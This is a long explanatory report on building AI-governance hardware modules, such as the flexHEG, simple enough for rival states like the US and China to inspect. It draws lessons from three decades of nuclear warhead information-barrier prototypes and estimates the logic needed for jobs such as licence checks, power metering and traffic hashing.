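# Designing AI governance hardware simple enough for rival states to verify

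## What would rival states have to check before trusting a shared governance chip?

A governance module is a separate device that attaches to AI computing hardware and records, checks or limits what that hardware does under an agreement. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised processors (AI chips or accelerators), which only a few companies design and manufacture, so someone could check a promise about AI development by examining the hardware. Within one country, a regulator can ask a cloud company to do the checking. The United States and China have no intermediary that both would admit to their data centres, and neither would let the other's inspectors read its models, data and code. A module would act as the intermediary by processing the sensitive material on site and releasing only a short answer.

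*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, calls the party that runs the AI hardware and claims to comply the Prover, and the party that checks the claim the Verifier. In a treaty between two powers, each government is the Prover for its own data centres and the Verifier for the other's, so each has to accept the same device in both roles.

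### The flexHEG proposal

The main example is the flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. David "davidad" Dalrymple, who works at the British research funder ARIA, developed the original concept. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) is an interim report on it. A three-part study followed in April 2025, starting with an overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025).

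A flexHEG consists of a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is a general-purpose processor that sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre, and the secure enclosure is a casing around both chips that shows or reacts to physical tampering. Data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt them, check them against agreed rules and sign a statement about them with a private key, a secret number stored on the device. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which device produced the signature. Outsiders might learn that a model took fewer than a certain number of arithmetic operations to train, and nothing else about it. Guarantee processors authenticate their messages to one another in the same way, so one statement can cover a training run across thousands of chips.

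How strong the enclosure has to be depends on the agreement. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a tamper-evident casing is enough if the parties only want to verify past behaviour, because inspectors would notice large-scale tampering. A promise about future use needs more, since a state could break the seals openly and carry on computing. The enclosure then has to disable the AI chip permanently, for instance by blowing fuses inside it, before the intruder gains control. The rules can change only when a set number of the parties sign an update. A processor that misses its update for, say, three months could stop the AI chip from running.

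As of November 2026, there is no public record of rival states jointly inspecting a governance module. Washington and Beijing agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue now exists and that a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents is on the way. Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected incident notification at most, far short of a treaty that would need shared hardware.

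### Why the vendor's own security features are not enough

AI chips already ship with functions that resemble a governance module. Secure boot makes a chip reject any firmware (the low-level code that runs the device) that lacks the manufacturer's signature. Nvidia's Confidential Computing shields a workload from the machine's operator and can sign a record of the software the chip loaded. An auditor could use that record and the developer's logs to check a claim about training. Petrie and Aarne think this may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a large effort to defeat the mechanism.

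The first problem for rival states is that a signature is only as trustworthy as whoever controls the signing keys, and the vendor controls them. A Chinese Verifier would be relying on an American company not to sign false firmware at the US government's request. An American Verifier would be in the same position with a chip from Huawei.

Baker and colleagues also give reasons to doubt the features even when the vendor is honest. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Customers pay for speed, and security features often slow chips down. A flaw in the silicon usually stays there because replacing chips is so expensive. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. As of April 2025, Nvidia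 did not claim that Confidential Computing withstands sophisticated physical tampering, and a state that owns the building housing the chips has unlimited time to tamper with them.

Dedicated security chips also have a poor record, as Baker and colleagues concede. They argue that a separate device is still the better option because its makers can choose the supply chain, give up performance for security, and attach it to AI chips that nobody trusts.

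### Two opposed fears

The Prover fears that the module will do more than it is supposed to. It would sit beside the country's most valuable computers, where a hidden function could copy out model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or shut down thousands of chips in a crisis. If the agreement includes enforcement, the module will have an off-switch by design, and the Prover has to be sure that there is no hidden way to trigger it.

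The Verifier fears a module that does too little, because the state under inspection may have helped design it and built in a weakness. Petrie and Aarne give the examples of an enclosure made deliberately vulnerable to one kind of laser attack and a data path whose wiring allows electrical interference under conditions that only its designer knows.

In the recorded talk *flexHEG*, Davidad sorts the trust requirements by the three classic goals of information security. The owner of the chips must be able to trust the module on confidentiality (nobody reads the data) and integrity (nobody alters it), whatever firmware updates come later. The governing authority must be able to trust that its limits on availability, meaning whether a computation can run at all, hold whatever the owner tries. The owner must also be able to trust that the module restricts computation only under openly disclosed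 policies.

A Prover can limit much of the spying risk without understanding the chip at all. It can keep the module off the internet, cap the amount of data that leaves, or install a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. The Verifier cannot isolate the module this way, because the module operates in the Prover's building. Isolation gives the Prover less protection against a hidden off-switch, because updates still have to come in, as often as every ten minutes in Davidad's version, and an incoming message can carry a trigger. A date can also serve as a trigger, because the flexHEG needs an accurate clock.

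The remedies also conflict, because the Prover wants to open the devices before installing them and the Verifier wants them to stay shut afterwards. The usual compromise is to dissect a random sample and seal the rest.

### Doing the job and doing nothing else

The 2024 interim report calls for justified trust that the mechanism "only does what it is expected to do". The mechanism must therefore do its job and do nothing else. Inspectors can test whether the module does its job by running workloads with known answers and comparing the results, but no number of tests can prove that it does nothing else.

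The only general way to rule out a hardware Trojan, a deliberate hidden change to a device, is to examine what the device consists of and account for all of it. Testing is not enough, because a small added circuit could stay idle until it receives one particular 128-bit pattern and then leak the private key. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 such patterns, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. Until the circuit received the right pattern, the device would pass every ordinary test. The designers of shared instruments for measuring nuclear warheads also faced this difficulty.

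### From the specification to the keys

A chip takes several forms on the way from an idea to a working device, and a change can enter at each step.

States would have to check the specification, which defines what the module should do, because even a flawless implementation would reproduce any weakness deliberately written into it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite speculation that the US National Security Agency put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Publishing the standards did not dispel the suspicion. Aarne and Petrie prefer to have the rivals write the specification together and justify every choice, so that an odd choice made for an ulterior motive stands out. Very suspicious states may insist on a design from scratch.

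Engineers then write the design as hardware code. Inspectors can read this code, test it and, if the design is narrow enough, prove mathematically that it matches the specification. This proof method, called formal verification, takes a lot of labour and works poorly on complex chips.

Design software translates the chip's design code into a netlist, which lists the chip's gates and connections, and then into a layout, the geometric drawing a factory uses to make the chip. An inspector could repeat the translation and compare the results, but the software does not always produce the same output twice, and translating one modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Alternatively, the inspector could work backwards, recovering the circuit from the layout, matching it to the netlist, and looking for analogue parts that a list of logic gates would not include.

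Rival states would also have to check the die, the finished piece of silicon, because someone at the factory may have altered it. The established check is delayering, in which a laboratory strips the chip layer by layer and images each one under an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so inspectors can only check a sample. If they dissect a fraction *p* of all devices and an attacker has slipped in *n* bad ones, the chance that the sample contains at least one bad device is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors dissect one device in a thousand, the chance is 63 per cent with 1,000 bad devices. With ten bad devices, the same formula gives 1 per cent. An attacker who wanted to train a large model secretly would need a great many compromised modules, but one who wanted to smuggle a finished model out of the system may need only one. The formula also assumes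 that the microscope always shows the change in a bad chip that inspectors examine.

After fabrication, the die goes into a package, the package onto a board and the board into an enclosure. An inspector who has cleared the silicon must still check that nobody has added a component beside it, and that the module in the data centre is the one that left the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras and resident staff from each bloc at the production sites, tamper-evident shipping, and random allocation of devices to customers so that nobody can buy up a bad batch. They worry most about the enclosure. Physical defences are less well understood than cryptography, and nobody can prove a casing correct the way one can prove a short program correct.

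Firmware needs a separate check because a chip normally measures its own firmware, and malicious firmware can return a false measurement. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning the memory that stores the firmware, ideally only the small part that runs first.

Finally, rival states would have to check who else knows the chips' private keys. Dissecting sample chips is of little use for this, because each device should hold a different key, and a clean sample reveals nothing about who knows the keys in the remaining devices. A manufacturer that kept copies could forge certificates from modules even if the silicon itself was flawless. The safeguard is to have both sides watch the keys being generated. Designers also normally hold the authority to sign firmware updates, and the parties would need a way to revoke it.

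### What "simple" means

Each of these checks gets harder as the device grows, which is the basic argument for keeping it simple. AI chips compete on speed, which pushes their makers towards the newest manufacturing process and designs they guard as trade secrets. A separate module is free of that pressure. Petrie and Aarne argue that a dedicated guarantee processor can be far easier to audit than a full accelerator because it can be "smaller, simpler, less performance sensitive", and because its makers could publish the design without exposing trade secrets. Baker and colleagues also want devices that are as simple as possible, identical for all parties and open to mutual vetting.

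A system's trusted computing base is all the parts that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, and the proposal amounts to making that base small. Evidence from software offers some support for this. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and researchers found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years despite decades of scrutiny. Some open-source hypervisors, programs that keep virtual machines apart on one computer, have only tens of thousands of lines. Baker and colleagues interviewed a security expert who would trust one in high-stakes use after extensive auditing.

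"Simple" covers at least five properties, though, and a chip can have one without the others:

- **Few gates.** The netlist is shorter, so people can read it, prove things about it and compare it with the layout.
- **Large features.** An older manufacturing process makes wires and transistors big enough to image with less effort. It has no bearing on whether the logic is easy to understand.
- **Regular structure.** In a chip that repeats one pattern many times, an irregularity should stand out. Petrie and Aarne suggest field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic is set after manufacture by loading a file, partly for this reason. An FPGA may still contain a very large number of gates.
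- **Little code.** A small processor can run an enormous program, in which case the complexity has only moved from the silicon into the firmware.
- **Low speed.** A slow module does not need the newest process, and it has less capacity to copy out secrets. It also sees less of what the AI chip is doing.

Petrie and Aarne would ideally give the flexHEG's guarantee processor enough computing power to recheck 1/192 of the work of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, along with encryption at 800 gigabits a second and storage for months of logs, though they say less computing power could be workable. A general-purpose processor on the scale they prefer is neither slow nor small, so the proponents' argument is much stronger for a module that has one narrow job than for the flexHEG.

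## What happened when nuclear rivals tried to build a shared measuring device?

Since the late 1980s, nuclear arms control engineers have worked on the same problem that a governance module poses, which is how to build an electronic device that handles one state's secrets and produces results a rival state will trust. They have built about a dozen prototypes, but none has yet been used on a warhead under an arms control agreement.

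The treaties between Washington and Moscow limited missiles, submarines and bombers, and inspectors inferred the number of warheads from these carriers. A treaty on the warheads themselves would need a way to tell a real warhead from a dummy, since a state could otherwise hand over dummies for destruction and keep the weapons. Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector that sorts the rays by energy can recognise a warhead through its container. But the resulting spectrum would also help a foreign expert work out how much material the weapon holds and how it is arranged, which every nuclear-armed state keeps secret.

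The proposed solution is the information barrier, usually defined as a set of technical and procedural measures that lets inspectors make an unclassified measurement on a classified object (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015). In practice it is a detector wired to a computer in a sealed box. The computer receives the whole spectrum, runs an agreed test and lights a green or a red lamp.

Arms control specialists call the Prover the host and the Verifier the inspector. The two have the same opposed fears as the parties to an AI agreement. The host's check for leaks is called certification, and the inspector's check for a rigged lamp is called authentication. These checks interfere with each other. Certification may give the host time alone with the device, and the host could use that time to tamper with it. After the measurement, the inspector may want to open the device, but the host will object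 if it could still hold secret data. Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that no system had satisfied both parties at once in thirty years of work.

### Three decades of prototypes

Designers have pursued two kinds of test. An attribute test checks agreed properties, such as whether the object contains more than two kilograms of plutonium. A template test compares the object's spectrum with one recorded earlier from a warhead that both sides accept as real, such as one that inspectors picked at random from the deployed force. Specialists generally consider template tests harder to cheat, but they require someone to protect a secret spectrum between inspections.

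Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States proposed an early system, CIVET, in 1988. Between 1999 and 2001, Sandia National Laboratories adapted it into the template-based Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS). Yan and Glaser report in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that TRIS reliably identified several types of weapon and component in tests at the Pantex weapons plant. TRIS does a modest calculation that reduces each spectrum to just 16 numbers, according to Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*.

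Rivals came closest to a joint device with the AVNG, a product of the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002 between the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scientists at the Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF designed it with support from two American laboratories. It tested for the presence of plutonium, a mass above two kilograms and a plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 ratio below 0.1. The initiative ended before the scientists finished the device, but both governments let the work continue under another agreement. In June 2009, the team demonstrated it at Sarov to a joint audience, using several kilograms of plutonium reference material.

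In August 2000, American laboratories showed a Russian delegation at Los Alamos a system that used five computers to check six plutonium attributes and displayed only yes or no. Princeton University's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* recounts a story from Glaser about Russian inspectors who visited the United States in the early 2000s. They were shown a green light as confirmation that a component was real, and one of them said it proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery.

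American designers then tried buying ordinary commercial parts blind and selecting them at random, so that nobody could know in advance which unit to sabotage. Britain and Norway started a joint project in 2007, the first between a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons. They published the hardware schematics and software and practised on a mock bomb containing cobalt-60 and sodium-22 in place of plutonium. The two countries are allies, so the trials did not test what happens between adversaries. China's Institute of Nuclear Physics and Chemistry, where Yan worked, completed its own six-attribute system in 2011.

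Most of these teams said they wanted simplicity. Kütt and Glaser compared what they actually used:

| System | Developer and period | Processor | Operating software |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Brookhaven, from 1988 | Intel 186 and an FPGA | Custom |
| Los Alamos demonstration | US laboratories, 2000 | Intel 386 and 486 | ROM-DOS and Windows |
| TRIS | Sandia, 1999–2001 | 586-class PC processor | ROM-DOS |
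| Next-generation attribute system | US laboratories, 2005–2008 | PC processor, with an 8-bit chip as the barrier | Windows XP and custom |
| UK-Norway | From 2007 | 8-bit ATmega2560, 16 MHz | Custom |
| Red Pitaya prototype | Princeton, from 2015 | ARM processor, 866 MHz, and an FPGA | Linux |
| 6502 prototype | Princeton, 2019 | 8-bit MOS 6502, 1 MHz | Apple IIe ROM |

### What blocked acceptance

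Yan and Glaser blame the inspector's fear of a trapdoor that lets fakes pass and the host's fear of a side channel, an unintended path by which secrets escape. Glaser also blames creeping complexity, in which somebody always adds one more function until nobody fully understands the machine, and cites the British-Norwegian design as an example.

Distrust of the electronics was probably not the only cause. The United States and Russia had wanted attribute measurements partly to show that plutonium entering Russia's Mayak storage site came from weapons. Russia decided to store only plutonium that it had first converted into unclassified forms, and the measurements never took place. No treaty required a warhead measurement either, so no government had to choose between accepting an imperfect device and losing an agreement it wanted. Engineers could not remove the suspicion, but it remains unknown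 how much suspicion a government would have tolerated under pressure.

Writers on AI verification sometimes state the failure more strongly. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya quotes a review as finding "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. He does not name the review, and the sentence does not appear in the conference version of Yan and Glaser's survey, so his post is the only source for the quotation. The claim itself has better support. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call authentication an open problem in arms control. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) judge that current inspection techniques cannot confirm that a chip with millions of transistors at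 around 50 nanometres contains no undeclared logic.

The United States and Russia nevertheless accepted simple electronics under New START, which expired in February 2026. The treaty allowed inspectors to use neutron detectors with commercial counters, mainly to confirm that certain objects on a missile or bomber were not nuclear. Inspectors who supplied the equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination with the inspectors present, and kept it in its own building between uses. The inspectors mostly checked only that the counter responded to a calibration source, and Vavrek and colleagues describe little or no testing of the software for tampering. Both governments accepted this because the counters measured almost nothing secret.

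By the mid-2010s some researchers had given up on making the electronics trustworthy. In a scheme from Princeton, the host preloads detectors with the negative of the warhead's neutron image. A genuine warhead cancels it out, so the inspector sees a blank. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested key parts of this scheme in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), using detectors that contain no electronics. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed a different physical method the same year, and one of its leaders told MIT News that nobody can hack the laws of nature. Glaser worked on the physical approach and on another that kept the computer but tried to make it simple enough to trust.

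### The Red Pitaya prototype

*Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, a June 2016 paper by Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser, describes a device built around a Red Pitaya, a small board that laboratories use for signal processing. It was the first computer the group tried. The board's main chip combines an FPGA with a two-core ARM processor. The group chose it because it can sample a detector's signal 125 million times a second, which removed the need for most of the usual electronics between the detector and the computer. The whole device cost about $700.

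When a gamma ray strikes the detector's sodium-iodide crystal, the crystal gives off a flash, and a photomultiplier turns the flash into a voltage pulse about three microseconds long. The area under the pulse is proportional to the ray's energy. Recording everything would produce about 220 megabytes a second, so the FPGA keeps the samples around a pulse only when the voltage crosses a set level. Linux programs then add up the samples in each pulse and sort the pulses into 2,500 energy bins.

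To compare two spectra, the software takes a running total of each from the lowest energy to the highest, as a share of all counts, and finds the largest gap between the two curves, known as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the genuine warhead. For the fake, the group added a weak caesium-137 source to the cobalt, which raised the count rate by about 7 per cent. In 50 one-minute runs on each, the average distance was 0.004 for the genuine item and 0.016 for the fake, both plus or minus 0.003. A threshold of 0.010 separated them. If the 0.003 is a standard deviation, that threshold is only two deviations from either average, and more runs would produce some wrong verdicts.

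The measurement worked, but the board did little to build trust. Its maker had not published the full hardware design, and the device depended on Linux and a large commercial chip. Kütt and colleagues called it an interim solution and suggested moving every function into the FPGA. That would remove the processor but leave open whether anyone can trust an FPGA. In a talk at a hacker congress in Leipzig in December 2017, Kütt and Glaser described the board as too complex to verify, according to Hackaday.

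### The 6502 prototype

Kütt and Glaser chose the MOS 6502, an 8-bit processor from the 1970s that ran early home computers and arcade games. Its smallest features measure 8 microns, hundreds of times larger than those of recent chips. Kütt and Glaser count 4,237 transistors, of which 1,019 serve only as resistors. *Vintage Verification* (Glaser and Kutt, 2018) had earlier given about 3,500. Hobbyists have photographed the chip and reconstructed its complete circuit, and one group built a working copy out of individual transistors.

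Kütt and Glaser offer two arguments for trusting the chip. It has so little computing power that an attacker would have very little room to hide extra functions. Its designers also could not have planted a back door for defeating warhead inspections, because nobody in the 1970s had thought of using the chip for inspections.

The prototype is an Apple IIe computer with two custom expansion cards. One card supplies high voltage to the photomultiplier. The other holds the peak of each pulse until a converter chip turns it into a number. The computer reads eight bits of that number, which gives 256 energy channels. Each event takes about 50 microseconds. A measurement ends after 262,144 events, which takes two to three minutes at the expected rate of 2,000 events a second at a distance of one metre.

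Welding rods containing thorium, wrapped around the crystal, emit gamma rays at a known energy of 2.614 million electronvolts. The program finds that peak and rescales the spectrum so that the peak falls in channel 226. It then merges the channels into twelve broad bins and compares them with the template by a chi-squared test:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the measured count in bin *i*, Tᵢ is the template's count, and the sum runs over the twelve bins. A large value means the item differs from the template.

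The genuine item was again cobalt-60, and the fake was cobalt-60 with a weak caesium-137 source added. The researchers built the template from the average of 150 measurements, then measured each item 150 times, and the scores formed two clearly separate groups. They chose the pass mark of 100 arbitrarily, since treaty parties would have to negotiate it. The spectra also matched those from a modern commercial instrument almost exactly. This is good evidence that a very primitive computer can do the job, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone could cheat, and it used laboratory sources with no plutonium or uranium.

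The transistor count also makes the device look a little simpler than it is, because it leaves out memory. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes and uses up to 1,500 more as working memory. That is up to 44,000 bits, and each bit takes roughly one transistor or more, so the memory in use contains about ten times as many transistors as the processor.

### Objections to old chips

A reader commenting on the Hackaday article raised the most obvious attack, in which someone uses current technology to build a modern processor and storage into what looks like a 6502 and records secret data. The reader said an X-ray would not show it. Kütt and Glaser had no finished answer in 2019. They planned to compare chips with the known 6502 layout by high-resolution X-ray microscopy, or to establish the age and origin of the parts directly. Whether imaging can expose a substitute depends partly on feature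 size. Relying on age is also difficult because a manufacturer still makes the 6502, so an inspector has to prove when a chip was made as well as verify its design.

The parts around the processor pose a similar problem. In the Leipzig talk, the two researchers gave the example of a tiny microcontroller that only handles timing on an analogue board. With altered code, it could store data or help fool the inspectors. Their Apple card therefore uses amplifiers, simple logic chips and a converter instead. The high-voltage supply is still a bought-in module, but they say they could replace it with separate components.

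Software is the other remaining weakness. Kowitt and colleagues think old computers make authentication easier but don't fully solve it, because somebody still has to check the stored program. A program of four thousand bytes is short enough to read line by line, but a reader may still miss code designed to deceive. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that misbehaves, was about the software for an imaginary information barrier. Kütt and Glaser have considered storing the program on punched cards, where both sides could see every bit.

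The Chaos Computer Club's abstract for the Leipzig talk described adding hidden functions to such basic technology as "difficult or impossible." Glaser later told Princeton University that a back door would be basically impossible, a stronger claim that nothing in the 2019 experiments supports. Glaser also described the device as a benchmark and invited others to build something simpler or to defeat it.

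### Work since 2019

Kowitt and colleagues took up the first half of that invitation. Their barrier, which teams from MIT and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described in May 2026, has no processor, memory or software. It consists of about 500 separate resistors, capacitors, transistors and similar parts, each large enough to X-ray or cut open.

The device uses a pulsed neutron beam. Fast neutrons reach the detector before slow ones, so arrival time reveals energy. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons at an energy that corresponds to an arrival time of 56 microseconds after the pulse. The circuit counts neutrons only between 54 and 58 microseconds, and again between 95 and 105 microseconds, where neither uranium isotope absorbs much. A row of LEDs shows the count in binary. The ratio of the two count rates was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium used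 as a fake, a difference of six standard deviations. The full signal passes through only 15 components before the circuit discards everything outside the agreed times. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam hides the warhead's true values even from someone who has the counts.

The authors acknowledge that an attacker could still substitute a component, and they have not dealt with the detector, the power supply or the neutron generator. They propose that the inspector supply *n* copies, of which the host destroys and examines all but two. They put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2 per cent for ten copies. That formula applies to an attacker who needs both surviving copies to be altered. A host worried about leaks must guard against even one altered copy, which has a 20 per cent chance of being among the last two of ten.

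Vavrek and colleagues developed a method for detecting tampering after the fact. The inspector runs an instrument through a secret list of random settings, hands it to the host, and repeats the list when it comes back. They planted malicious code that duplicated a tenth of the gamma-ray events between two and three in the afternoon, and the repeat run raised an alarm in 38 of 100 measurements. For a second attack, it raised an alarm in 70 of 100. Code that activated only in the presence of plutonium would have gone undetected, because they tested with caesium. They also expect the method to be of limited use with information barriers, which release only one to six bits and so leave the inspector little to compare.

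Some governments have continued to practice verification together. The Quadrilateral Nuclear Verification Partnership, whose members (Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States) are not rivals, ran a warhead verification exercise in 2020 and demonstrated data authentication in 2022. Researchers have also proposed running the comparison on encrypted measurements, but *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, a 2023 paper on that idea, describes the search for an optimal protocol as unfinished.

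### How well does the comparison fit AI hardware?

Speed is the largest difference. The 6502 barrier reads 2,000 eight-bit numbers a second, or 16 kilobits. Cankaya estimates that 400 gigabits a second, 25 million times as much, would carry all the user traffic of a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, even with wasteful packaging. If the 6502 could take in one byte on every tick of its clock, it would still be 50,000 times too slow. The gap is wider for a flexHEG's guarantee processor, which would ideally handle twice that data centre's traffic.

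A warhead barrier also works for a few minutes with both parties watching, and they can set its bins and thresholds before the first inspection and not change them afterward. A flexHEG would run for years in the Prover's building, with a network connection, private keys and rules that change by update. Every new rule is new software that the parties would have to check. Kowitt and colleagues avoid this by using no software, but changing what their device measures means altering the circuit.

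AI is easier to verify than warheads in some respects. Radiation counts are random, so a warhead test needs a tolerance, and cheating within that tolerance can go undetected. Digital traffic is exact, so two devices that hash the same data should produce identical results, and the Prover can recompute a hash to check that no other information left the building. AI inspectors also do not need a trusted reference warhead, which is itself difficult to authenticate.

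Having few transistors and large features, like the 6502, would help with any chip, provided the job is small enough. The other argument for the 6502, its age, does not apply to AI governance, because no processor from the 1970s could keep up with AI traffic. A governance module would need a new chip, and an attacker would know what it was for even if the factory used an older process.

New START's neutron counters suggest that the information a device collects matters as much as how simple the device is. Rivals accepted commercial electronics that they had barely checked for tampering, because the readings revealed little. A governance module that only measured the volume of traffic on a cable would be in a similar position, but one that read the traffic to hash it would have to be trusted to keep the contents secret, as an information barrier is.

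## What can a very simple module do, and how much logic does each job need?

Designers have proposed governance modules for jobs of very different difficulty. The easiest needs little more than a clock that can sign its readings, and the hardest amounts to running an AI model. In rough order of difficulty, the jobs are:

| Job | Data it needs | How fast it must run | Older process? |
|---|---|---|---|
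| Signed counter or clock | Clock ticks or counted events | One signature now and then | Yes |
| Licence check | A short signed message | Every few minutes to every few months | Yes |
| Power metering | Current and voltage | One reading a second, or a detailed waveform | Yes |
| Hashing traffic | Every byte on the tapped link | About 400 Gb/s for the user traffic of 100,000 GPUs | Yes for the hashing, doubtful for the link |
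| Encrypting links and approving connections | Every byte between chips, and a list of approved chips | 128 to 900 GB/s for each chip | Yes for approval, doubtful for encryption |
| Re-running a sample of computations | Inputs, outputs and code of the sample | Ideally 1/192 of a Blackwell chip | Only if the checks can be slow |
| Counting operations across a cluster | Each chip's own count, and a log attached to its messages | In step with traffic between chips | Yes for the logic, doubtful for memory and links |
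| Running model evaluations | The whole model and the test questions | As fast as one or more AI chips | No |

### Counters, licences and power meters

A signed counter adds up hours of operation, or events on the AI chip, and signs the total for the Verifier. Counting takes almost no logic, so most of the circuitry is for the signature. The device has to store a private key, so the parties must still settle who else might hold a copy. Petrie and Aarne would include a real-time clock so that rules can refer to dates. A module could count the AI chip's clock cycles instead, but an operator could then leave chips idle and save up permitted time for later. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to limit this.

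A metering module's total is only as reliable as the signal it counts. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own arithmetic operations, instructions and data transfers, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). But Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari rates them the weakest basis for metering against a determined opponent.

In a licence check, an authority signs a short message containing an expiry date and the oldest version of the rules that the authority still allows. The module checks the signature, compares the date and version with its own, and lets the AI chip keep running if all three checks pass. Under a milder agreement, the module would only report a lapsed licence. Any channel can deliver the message, so the module needs no internet connection. The only key it needs for this job is the authority's public key,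 so it doesn't have to hold a secret that an intruder could steal.

Petrie and Aarne also give an example program of about 20 lines that checks whether enough parties have signed an update. Most of the logic is in the hash function and signature checker that the program calls.

A design by James Petrie, described by Ansari, gives a rough size for a licence checker. Petrie would build blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors into the AI chip. Each block checks licences and uses up an allowance as the chip works. A block is at most nine or ten times the size of the 6502, the 1970s processor from the warhead prototype. Ten thousand copies would take up at most 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but each is exposed on the chip's surface, and the vendor would have to make them all on its newest process. A separate module could use a single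 block made on an old process, but someone would then have to stop the owner from disconnecting it.

A power meter measures current and voltage on the supply to a chip, a rack or a building. It doesn't require a modern chipmaking process, and the same meter works with any brand of AI chip. A flexHEG prototype uses high-resolution power measurements, which Petrie and Aarne consider hard to falsify without physical changes.

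Power readings give little information about what a chip is doing. Ansari points out that a meter alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that nobody has published false-alarm rates. Software that also uses network traffic and processor load has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. A meter is better at setting an upper limit on how many chips can run at full power. Nvidia's B200 chip uses up to 1,200 watts, so a 12-megawatt supply can run at most about 10,000 of them at full power.

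### Hashing what goes in and out

Hashing is the easiest job that has to keep up with the data centre. A network tap hashes the packets that cross it and sends only the hashes to the Verifier, who can later choose a hash and require the Prover to produce the matching data.

Cankaya's estimate of 400 gigabits a second for 100,000 GPUs is a rounded figure. The calculation behind it appears in Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They assume that each GPU produces 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, and that each token leaves in its own packet of about 200 bytes:

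100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 GB/s = 320 Gb/s

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, takes in 512 bits at a time and mixes them in over 64 rounds. A simple circuit, or core, does one round per clock tick. At 200 MHz, a speed that personal computers reached in the 1990s, one core handles

512 bits × 200,000,000 ÷ 64 = 1.6 Gb/s

so 400 Gb/s needs 250 cores. Extra cores cannot speed up the hashing of one long stream, because each block depends on the one before, so the module has to share out separate packets among them. SHA-256 also pads every message, and a 200-byte packet fills four blocks when the data alone would fill just over three. Hashing 200 million such packets a second would occupy 256 cores, close to the number for the rounded 400 gigabits.

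A core that computes one round per tick normally stores 512 bits of message, 256 bits of working state and the 256-bit hash so far, or 1,024 bits in all. A common type of storage cell uses about 20 transistors per bit, so storage alone takes about 20,000 transistors, roughly five times as many as the whole 6502. Storage for 250 cores takes about 5 million, or 1,200 times as many as the 6502, not counting the mixing circuits.

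Nobody could trace 5 million transistors the way hobbyists traced the 6502 processor. But the cores are identical, so an inspector would have to understand only one and confirm that the others match it. Personal-computer processors of the mid-1990s had several million transistors, so the hashing does not need a modern manufacturing process.

The total depends on the hash function. Cankaya and colleagues favour SHA-3, which takes in 1,088 bits every 24 rounds, so it handles nearly six times as much data per tick. On a 200 MHz chip, about 45 SHA-3 cores could replace the 250. On an FPGA, they estimate that one core would use about 5,500 lookup tables (the small memories that stand in for gates) and process 34 Gb/s. Twelve such cores would cover 400 Gb/s and fill about 13 per cent of a chip that costs around $4,000.

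Putting more tokens in each packet would save even more. Most of each 200-byte packet is overhead around a single token. With ten tokens per packet, the output would fall to about 40 Gb/s, which 25 SHA-256 cores could handle.

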